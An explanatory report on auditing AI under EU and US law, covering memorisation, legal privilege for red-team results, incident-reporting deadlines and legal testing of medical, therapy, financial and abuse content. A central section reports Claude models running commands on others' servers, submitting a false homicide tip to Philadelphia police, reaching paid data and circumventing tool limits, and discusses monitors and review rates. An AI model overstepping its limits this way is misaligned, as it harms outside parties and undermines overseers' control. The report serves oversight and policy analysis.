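Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act allows developers to show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies.

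Under the safety chapter, a developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before releasing a model with systemic risk. The report describes the model and its expected uses, the risks identified, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer must supply random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations, so that the AI Office can read some of what the model wrote as well as the scores. The Code requires every report to consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, but not memorisation.

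The copyright chapter deals with memorised text more directly. Signatories commit to using appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content, and to forbidding infringing uses in their terms of use. They do not have to measure how much the model has memorised or how often the safeguards fail, and the Code sets no acceptable failure rate. A developer could meet the commitment on safeguards with a good output filter and still lose a case like the one in Munich, because that case also concerned the model's weights.

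### Memorisation in system cards

Outsiders can usually read only the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. The Act does not require a system card to cover memorisation. If a card omits the subject, an auditor cannot tell whether the developer tested for memorisation or what it found.

When developers do report memorisation, they usually give the rate from the fifty-token prefix test. For a commercial model, that rate means little unless the developer also reports which texts it tested, whether it tested the model before or after chat training, how the model scored on unseen text, and whether fine-tuning brought memorised text back. An auditor with the power to demand documents should ask for these results even if the model card contains no figure, since the developer may have run tests without publishing them.

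### What the Commission can demand

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. The timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* excluded the fines from the August 2025 start. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported at the time that penalties would start on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

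Since that date the Commission has also been able to require documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the programming interface or source code. It can order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model. A regulator with these powers could require a controlled memorisation test and check the result.

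The July amendment gave the AI Office further powers over finished products. With some exceptions, it alone now supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal files. They can also order a company to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order resembles the one to preserve ChatGPT's logs, but the AI Office can issue one without a lawsuit. A company that obstructs an investigation risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

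A national authority would oversee the hospital's assistant, because the assistant's supplier did not make the underlying model. Neither the AI Office nor any national authority can enforce Article 12 against a recruiting tool until December 2027.

### Red-team results under legal privilege

Some lawyers advise companies to protect red-team results with attorney-client privilege, the American rule that protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to obtain or give legal advice. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, explain that thorough testing produces extensive records, which an opponent in court can use to prove that a company knew about a flaw it didn't repair. They fear that companies will write less down if every report may become evidence against them.

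Eichen and colleagues advise companies to run two separate programmes. Engineers test performance as usual, while outside lawyers direct another team that looks for legal problems, such as copied text or discrimination in hiring. The approach follows a case about a data breach at the retailer Target, which ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers. The court accepted that the second was privileged. When Eichen and colleagues wrote, no court had directly decided whether privilege also covers AI red teaming. They expected it would if lawyers directed the tests in order to give legal advice and the company restricted who saw the results.

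The most serious findings may be in the privileged programme, which the company will not show an auditor. The ordinary test file can then look complete and reassuring even though the company sent every awkward question to its lawyers. Privilege is also safer when few employees see the report, so it may be kept from engineers who might have been able to repair the flaw.

Sharing test results with a regulator can end their legal privilege, and possibly that of related documents. Eichen and colleagues therefore say it is safest to give regulators and the public nothing based on the privileged tests, or as little as possible. This is hard to reconcile with European law, which requires a developer whose model poses systemic risk to document its adversarial testing and lets the Commission demand the documents. A company worried about a lawsuit in America might prefer to wait for a binding demand,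 because an American court is less likely to treat compelled disclosure as waiving the privilege.

Privilege also has limits in the United States. It protects the lawyer's report but not the facts in it, so the other side can question employees under oath about what the system does, even if they learned it only from the report. It also does not normally cover routine business records, which would include a recruiting tool's logs. In Europe, the provider of a high-risk system will have to include all test reports in its technical documentation. A company may argue that its lawyers' tests were not part of testing the product, but that argument will sound weak if the company changed the product because of those tests. In competition investigations, the EU's Court of Justice protects communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe but not with a company's own lawyers. If it takes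 the same view of the AI Act, privilege would not stop the Commission from obtaining a memo from the in-house legal team.

The case for privilege is strongest where testing is voluntary, because a company that fears its own reports can stop testing. It is weaker where the law requires the tests, though a company may still write more frankly to its lawyers than to a regulator. An auditor can respect the privilege and still ask for a list of every test, including those whose results the company withholds, with the date, model version, subject and team for each. American courts generally expect a similar list from a party that withholds privileged documents. If the list includes a test for copied text on a version that is still available, the auditor can run its own test on that version.

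## Anthropic's late discovery of what its models had done

A company that keeps thorough logs may still not know what its models have done until somebody examines the logs. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites. The company found most of the cases by searching its stored transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during a task. One case, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, had gone unnoticed for 72 days.

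### Four kinds of action

Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups. Park's (2026) summary for Korean developers, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, lists the models and settings for each.

| What Claude did | Models named | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on someone else's server by exploiting a software flaw | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Tests of web research and science, and internal evaluations |
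| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model | Tests of computer and web use, and internal use |
| Reached data that required an access token or a fee | Mythos 5 | A test of expert knowledge, and internal use |
| Got around limits on its tool for reading web pages | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others | Internal use |

Anthropic noticed the last of these itself, and the operator of an outside service that Claude had been using also wrote to complain. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld most names and many details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can check very little of the account.

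Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. Many of the cases come from evaluations, partly because developers usually run public web-search tests on the real internet. Finding obscure facts online is hard to simulate, and developers have to use the same set-up if they want to compare scores. Anthropic also runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, which gives even rare behaviour many chances to appear.

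### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic began its search in July, after an incident at OpenAI. It started with cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a practice system and is supposed to have no internet access. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, and found three incidents in which the model had compromised real infrastructure, or about one per 47,000 runs. The earliest dated from April.

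The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four such incidents from a much larger scan. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One incident includes four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website, so there were more runs than incidents.

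Anthropic then reviewed evaluations that deliberately gave models internet access. It first looked for anything as serious as the summer incidents, found nothing, and then searched for less serious cases. It is still reviewing lower-risk transcripts, its staff's use of Claude and the environments in which it trains models online.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report's four categories could therefore cover a handful of cases or hundreds. An auditor would need all three figures for each kind of evaluation, because the rate in tests without internet access can't be used to infer the rate in tests with it.

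Anthropic considers the October cases "significantly less severe" than the earlier ones and says they had "minimal real-world impact" and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. This is the company's assessment of its own products. For the summer incidents, it gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that works on AI oversight, welcomed the October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

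Stored transcripts can also be used to test explanations of a model's behaviour. One explanation for the summer attacks was that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic changed a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The mistaken instructions therefore do not fully explain that model's behaviour.

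### The tip to the Philadelphia police

The Philadelphia police accept tips about open cases through a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the false tip submitted there. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

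The model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 pm | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
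| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make it public | 83 |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* also dates the notification to 7 October. A note in Anthropic's report dates it to 8 October, after the company had finished its technical review. TechCrunch reports that Anthropic notified the police on the 7th and met them the next day, which could explain the difference.

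The police had a record of the tip too. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that after Anthropic called, they found it in the website's files, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They could hardly have traced an anonymous message to an AI company on their own.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Of the 81 days, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The remaining nine are easier to defend, because a company has to establish what happened before it alarms the police, though Anthropic could have made a short preliminary call.

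Anthropic believes that Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, which fits the task it had been given. A detective reading the tip could not have known that. The company is also right that the impact was small, but a spam label kept the tip from investigators, and a message with a plausible name and telephone number might have reached them. Grading severity by outcome alone would have given that message a different rating, although the model's behaviour would have been much the same.

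### Recording, reviewing and alerting

Anthropic's logging seems to have worked in this case, since the company could still quote both the instructions and the tip months later. The review, in which a person or a program examines the log, came late. An alert also notifies someone who can act, ideally while the task is still running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on monitoring after the fact and on measures that block an action.

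Each stage has its own measure.

| Measure | Calculation | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs reviewed | Runs examined ÷ all runs in the period | Not public |
| Time to detection | Date of discovery − date of the action | 72 days |
| Time to notification | Date the affected party was told − date of discovery | 9 days |

The share of runs reviewed matters most for rare events. Suppose a company examines a random 10% of its runs, and its reviewers recognise 80% of the incidents they look at. The chance of catching any one incident is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. If the same misbehaviour happens in 20 runs, the chance of catching at least one rises to 81%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find repeated misbehaviour, but the company has to scan every run to have a good chance of finding a single false tip.

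Scanning every transcript requires software, which raises some false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, a scan of 481 million would produce about 48,000 false alarms for people to read. A company can reduce that number by setting a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more incidents. The share of runs scanned is therefore of little use without the monitor's error rates.

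Detection times can also mislead. A company can calculate them only for incidents it has found, so one that catches obvious failures within an hour and never finds the subtle ones will report an excellent average. Anthropic's 72 days became public because it went back and looked. An auditor who treated the figure as just a bad score would be rewarding companies that don't look. It is better to ask for the average, the longest delay and the period the search covered. The search must also happen before the company deletes the logs, which it may do for privacy reasons.

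Anthropic had begun to move from review towards alerts before it found the tip. Its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a classifier meant to detect a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier would probably not have flagged the police tip even if it had existed in July, because Claude was supposed to be online and filling in a form is ordinary web use.

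In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It has taken some public tests offline, stopped running others, and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also says that new tooling blocked every case in the report in testing. This test is necessary but fairly easy to pass, because the developers knew those cases. A harder test would use incidents they had never seen, along with thousands of harmless tasks to measure how often the tooling blocks legitimate work.

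Running these evaluations offline protects other people's websites, but it also removes the conditions in which the behaviour appeared. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but customers often give agents vague instructions. If Anthropic tests only offline, it may learn about the next such failure from a customer or the operator of an affected website.

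### What the reporting deadlines cover

Developers of advanced models already have legal deadlines for reporting incidents. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, sets them by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

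California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- a theft of model weights, or a loss of control over a model, that causes death or injury;
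- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, but amendments brought its definitions close to California's.

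| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Did it cover the police tip? | Would nine days have met the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | No; none of the listed harms occurred | Yes, under the 15-day limit |
| SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No; no death, injury or catastrophic risk | Yes |
| RAISE Act | No; it starts on 1 January 2027 | No, for the same reasons as SB 53 | No |

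SB 53's reporting duty is also limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anthropic has not said publicly whether Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, exceeds that threshold.

The commands Claude ran on other people's servers are closer to being reportable incidents. A regulator could call them a cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, though Anthropic would presumably reply that they were not serious. The summer incidents are harder to dismiss, because the models compromised real organisations' systems. They still don't obviously meet California's definition, since nobody appears to have been hurt.

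All three deadlines start only once the company knows something, so the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip would not have counted. If New York's rule had applied, it would have required a report by 1 October, six days before the police heard, but the report would have gone to a state office that might not have passed it to Philadelphia.

Legislators could require companies to scan every run that has internet access within, say, a week, and to promptly tell whoever runs an affected website. A company could then break the rule by failing to look, which is hard to do under the present deadlines. This would be more workable than starting the deadline on the day of the incident, which would make companies liable for failures they had no realistic way of noticing. Cost is an objection, especially for small developers, but limiting the duty to runs that can affect outsiders would reduce it.

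### The American and European inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, before the October report. In mid-October the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

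The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it does not need an incident to meet California's definition. A deception case would compare what the company told customers about its safeguards with what it knew at the time, so the dates of discovery matter a great deal. An assurance about monitoring that Anthropic gave in August might have been honest then but misleading if repeated after 28 September. In an unfairness case, the agency would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and a tip that ended up in a spam folder would do little to prove that. The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of a violation by early December.

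By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The reported concern is that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, which fits the summer incidents better than the police tip.

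Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exclusion is sensible because a laboratory would struggle to experiment if every failed prototype had to comply with rules for finished products. On this reading, a model's misbehaviour in its developer's own evaluation before release is still a research matter, even if it affects other people's websites.

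The argument is strongest for the unreleased research model that attacked outside systems during the summer, and weak for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had been selling since October 2025, nine months before the tip. A company could answer that it was testing a new use of the model, but the text refers to the period before the model itself reaches the market.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing narrowly, as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. An evaluation on the live internet sounds like real-world testing, but Anthropic could argue that a web-search benchmark falls outside this definition because it measures ability rather than legal compliance.

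A broad reading of the exclusion also fits badly with the rest of the law. Developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks, and under the Code they do much of that work before release. If everything before release were exempt, the Commission would struggle to examine the tests those assessments rely on. The exclusion requires research to comply with other applicable EU law, so a developer that won this argument could still face data-protection or cybercrime rules if its model broke into a European company's systems.

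## Content the law forbids or reserves to professionals

Red teams usually grade a model's outputs as harmful or harmless, but for regulated content they have to apply a legal rule, which can give a different result. A cruel poem about a colleague may do harm without breaking any law. A correct answer about a medicine may be illegal if the product giving it lacks a required approval. *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), a white paper from DLA Piper, a law firm that sells such testing, calls correct but illegal outputs "accurate yet unlawful".

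What the law allows also depends on the country, the user and the product. British law treats a realistic AI-generated image of child abuse much like a photograph, even if the child does not exist. The US Supreme Court struck down a similar ban in 2002, so American prosecutors rely largely on obscenity law for such images. A tester who reports "illegal content" therefore has to name the law, the place and the kind of user.

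Keeping child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime. Copied lyrics and leaked patient records can also break the law, but a tester can normally keep them as evidence.

### Why developers could not test for abuse material

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that making, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images is illegal in Britain, including images made with AI. A red team may therefore commit a crime if its test causes a model to produce such an image. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concludes that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. It describes the same legal risk for extreme pornography and for intimate images of people who did not consent.

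Possessing written guidance on how to abuse children is an offence in Britain, so a chatbot's answer can incriminate a tester even if it contains only text.

Counting the abuse images that circulate online does not replace testing, because the totals don't show which model made an image or whether its developer's safeguards failed. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report refers to a web page, which may hold many images. The notes to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) show that the number of AI images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, while the share in the most severe category grew. IWF (2026) reports finding more AI-generated images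 in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Britain's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025 the British government announced a scheme to let approved organisations run these tests without committing an offence. It named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and a government department could also qualify. The Crime and Policing Act, which Parliament passed in spring 2026, lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test whether a technology was made to produce prohibited material or could produce it.

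The Act leaves most of the conditions to later regulations. Under those regulations, ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to cover their costs, and make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The government promised to set up a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect the researchers' wellbeing. The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, promised strict oversight when the House of Lords debated the scheme (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

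The bill at first covered only systems that generate abuse images. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government widened it to cover other child-abuse content, such as advice on grooming, along with extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The addition of written advice matters most for language models.

The power to make the regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but both Houses of Parliament must approve them, and none appear to be in force as of early December. A written answer of 5 June, in UK Parliament's *Internet* (2026), said the government had "legislated to enable authorised safety testers". That is accurate, but readers could easily think testing had begun. Until the regulations exist, a developer that generates the material in a test has no more protection than before.

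The scheme is also voluntary, so the developers with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to apply. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the scheme but wanted testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). In January 2026 an MP asked whether ministers would make guidance from Britain's AI Security Institute and Thorn, an American child-protection group, mandatory for all developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Asked later that month about making tests a legal requirement, a minister replied that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment (Parallel Parliament).

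Auditors normally want to see a test's outputs, but very few people may lawfully look at the outputs of an authorised test of this kind. A usable report could give the model version, the number of attempts, and how many outputs trained analysts judged illegal in each category, without including any of the material. A second authorised body would have to repeat part of the test to check the count, which would be especially important where the developer had tested its own model.

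### The European ban of December 2026

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The July amendment that postponed the rules on high-risk systems also added this ban. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the ban does not exempt systems already on the market. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

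A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system intended to make this material. It can also break the rule with a general-purpose system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that comes to light. This applies only if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

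Each part of this standard calls for different evidence.

| What the rule asks | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Was the misuse foreseeable? | User complaints, published incidents, and the list of misuses the provider considered |
| Can others reproduce it? | Failures per number of attempts, in new conversations, on a named version |
| Does it take significant modification? | Results for the product as customers receive it, with ordinary settings |
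| Do the safeguards reliably prevent it? | The share of prohibited requests they blocked, with a margin of error, for each language and type of request |
| Does the provider correct misuse? | The time from each report to the repair, and a new test afterwards |

The third question will be difficult to answer for models with downloadable weights, because a little further training can undo their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues reported. A provider could call this training a significant modification, but a regulator could reply that it is cheap and widely known, and therefore foreseeable.

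The rule contains no number for "reliably", and a test with no failures does not prove a failure rate of zero. If a safeguard blocks all n prohibited requests in a test, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 requests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. If users made 200,000 similar requests a month, up to 200 could succeed. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble those of real offenders, but real offenders adapt when a safeguard stops them.

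The ban does not appear to include a defence for testers, and EU countries must criminalise producing abuse images. A provider can still disconnect the image generator, send prohibited requests to the filter and record whether it blocks them. This tests the filter without creating an image, but it can't show what the model would have produced if the filter had missed a request. Because the most direct test may be illegal, a regulator will probably have to accept weaker evidence.

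Tests involving intimate images of adults are easier to run, because testers can use pictures of adults who have explicitly agreed. But the model receives the same picture whether or not the person consented. A provider that relies on consent therefore needs evidence of how it verifies consent, which testing the model's outputs won't provide.

### American proposals for a safe harbour

American federal law has no general exemption for red teams that generate child sexual abuse material. It gives a narrow defence to someone charged with possessing fewer than three images who promptly destroyed or reported them. A systematic test would soon produce too many images to qualify.

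In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their products in good faith. Such a promise would help with most kinds of red teaming, but a company can waive only its own rules and claims, not federal criminal law, which only Congress can change. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, has argued that Congress should protect companies that test their models for this material in good faith.

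An offender could claim to be a researcher. Requiring authorisation in advance, as Britain plans to, guards against this better than a good-faith defence that a court examines after an arrest. However, advance authorisation would tend to exclude small research groups and would let the government choose who may criticise a product.

Testing also creates new abuse images, which may resemble real children and could leak. These risks are a good reason to limit how many images a test produces and how long anyone keeps them. They are a weaker reason to forbid testing altogether, because offenders will try the same requests after release, without limits or supervision.

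Victims' lawyers may also worry that companies would use a safe harbour to escape responsibility for their products. Congress could prevent this by protecting only the testing. A company that found a serious failure and released the model anyway would remain liable for the release, and its test report would be evidence of what it knew.

### Physicians test four chatbots

Medical answers are lawful to produce and keep, so researchers can publish them and let other doctors disagree. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos and colleagues (2025) tested Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on 222 questions seeking advice on internal medicine, women's health and children's health. Physicians led the evaluation of all 888 answers.

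The share of answers judged problematic ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The share judged unsafe, a more serious verdict, ranged from about 5% for Claude to about 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. With 222 answers per chatbot, the 95% interval is roughly 3% to 9% for the lowest unsafe rate and 9% to 18% for the highest. The difference between the lowest and highest rates is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the sample is too small to rank chatbots whose rates were close.

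All four models tested are now old. The test used one answer per question, so it does not show how often a chatbot would repeat an unsafe answer. The rates also lack a baseline, such as answers from doctors or a web search to the same questions, so a reader can't tell whether a patient would have been safer asking elsewhere.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, tested a newer product, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 for questions about health. They used 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the details to collect 960 responses. In cases that doctors considered emergencies, the product recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time. It handled classic emergencies such as strokes well but underestimated less obvious ones. The 52% rate is not comparable with the 5% to 13% in the earlier study, because Ramaswamy and colleagues chose cases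 to test triage, whereas most patients' questions do not concern emergencies. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

A good score on written questions doesn't guarantee a good result for patients, because testing answers alone can miss what happens when patients use them. Bean and colleagues (2026), also in *Nature Medicine*, gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no more often than people who used their usual sources. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer ones may do better.

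None of these studies shows that a company broke the law. "Unsafe" was a medical judgement. A general chatbot's wrong answer may be lawful, although a patient harmed by it might still sue. A regulator can use the results as evidence of risk but has to establish separately which legal duty applied.

### One dose in three settings

Suppose a prescription drug's label gives the adult dose as 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, halved for people with poor kidney function. Someone enters a weight of 60 kilograms and poor kidney function into software, which calculates 10 × 60 = 600, halves it and answers "300 milligrams". The answer is medically correct, but its legal status in the United States depends on the setting.

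| Setting | Likely legal position | What a tester has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A patient asks a general chatbot | Probably lawful if the company does not offer the chatbot for dosing; if it does, the company may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Advertising, terms of use and the chatbot's own description of itself |
| A nurse asks a hospital's support software | Can be lawful without FDA approval if the nurse can review the basis of the recommendation | Whether the screen shows the label text, the patient's details and the calculation |
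| A patient asks a product that the FDA has approved for dosing this drug in adults | Lawful within the approved use | Whether the version, drug and patient match the approval |

Whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. Congress excluded some software that supports health professionals from this regulation, provided that the professionals can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The exclusion does not cover software for patients. If the nurse's screen showed only "300 milligrams", without the reasons for it, the product might lose the exclusion even though the answer was correct.

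A product can answer questions that its approval doesn't cover. If someone enters a child's weight, the product described in the table may give a fluent answer for a patient outside its approved use. Replacing the product's language model could also require a new review.

Since January 2026, California has forbidden AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional when it does not. A chatbot that introduces a dose with "as your nurse" could break that rule even if the dose is correct.

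Red teams therefore have to consider both the text of such an answer and whether the product can distinguish professionals from other users. A patient can type "I am a nurse" into a public chatbot, so a company that relies on this distinction needs accounts tied to verified professionals.

### Illinois's law on AI therapy

The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Illinois passed in August 2025, reserves therapy to licensed professionals. A company may not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. With a client's written consent, they may also use it for some supporting tasks, such as analysing recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it suggests. The state can fine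 violators up to $10,000 for each violation.

The ban applies however good the advice is, so a chatbot that conducts an excellent therapy session without a therapist can still break the law. The Act exempts publicly available self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, even if the material is poor.

General chatbots are harder to classify because one may respond to a user's account of a divorce with sympathy and sensible suggestions, even though its developer never offered it as a therapist. A tester can record how the company advertises the product, whether the chatbot claims to provide therapy, and whether it starts giving treatment as a long conversation goes on. These records would help a regulator decide whether the company was offering therapy, but not how far the law extends.

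The rules also vary by state. Nevada's 2025 law focuses on AI products that claim to provide mental health care, and Utah's requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A company could therefore need different tests for the same product in different states, and would have to know where its users are.

Supporters of the Illinois ban can argue that people in distress should not depend on a product when no licensed person is responsible for its mistakes. The strongest argument against the ban is that many people can't afford a therapist or face a long wait for one, and a supervised study might show that a particular product helps them. A flat ban gives companies little reason to run such a study in Illinois.

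### What American brokers have to supervise

Financial advice depends on the customer in a similar way. A chatbot that explains how bonds work is educating its user, but a broker's chatbot that tells a retired customer to buy a particular bond may be making a recommendation, which under American rules must be in that customer's best interest. A red team can find where the chatbot moves from education to recommendation by asking similar questions with increasing personal detail.

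The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, applies its existing rules whatever technology a firm uses. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA reminded firms that their duty to supervise their business extends to generative AI. It has also said that firms are responsible for their communications with customers even when AI writes them.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and having people review outputs for errors and bias. The report creates no new legal duties, so failing to store a prompt is not automatically a violation. However, other American rules already require brokers to keep business communications, generally for at least three years, and these rules can cover a chatbot's messages to customers. The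 EU's AI Act sets a shorter minimum of six months for logs.

An examiner investigating a complaint about a recommended bond would need the same kinds of records as the auditor of the hospital's hiring assistant, plus the customer information available to the chatbot at the time. The chatbot's answer alone would not show whether the bond suited the customer.

### Lawyers as red teams

Engineers often do not know which answers break the law, so some companies pay lawyers to look for them. At DLA Piper, lawyers use a system much as customers would and try to elicit answers that could violate the rules for that product. They consider consumer protection, children's privacy, FDA regulations and the unauthorised practice of medicine, among other things. The firm reports testing a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and for physicians, and a company-wide AI assistant, all for very large companies.

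According to DLA Piper, legally risky answers often appeared in ordinary use as well as under attack. Small changes could turn general information into something resembling medical advice. Replacing one component, such as the model that writes summaries, sometimes weakened safeguards that engineers thought they had not changed. The firm therefore recommends testing at regular intervals instead of relying on engineers to predict which changes will matter.

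These findings are plausible, but the white paper is marketing and carries the label "Attorney Advertising". It gives no failure rates, numbers of attempts or results that an outsider could check. The firm concludes that lawyers still find subtle legal risks better than automated tests do, but it has a financial interest in that conclusion because it sells lawyers' time. It acknowledges that people can't cover enough combinations of questions and users, and is developing AI agents to generate more tests under a lawyer's direction.

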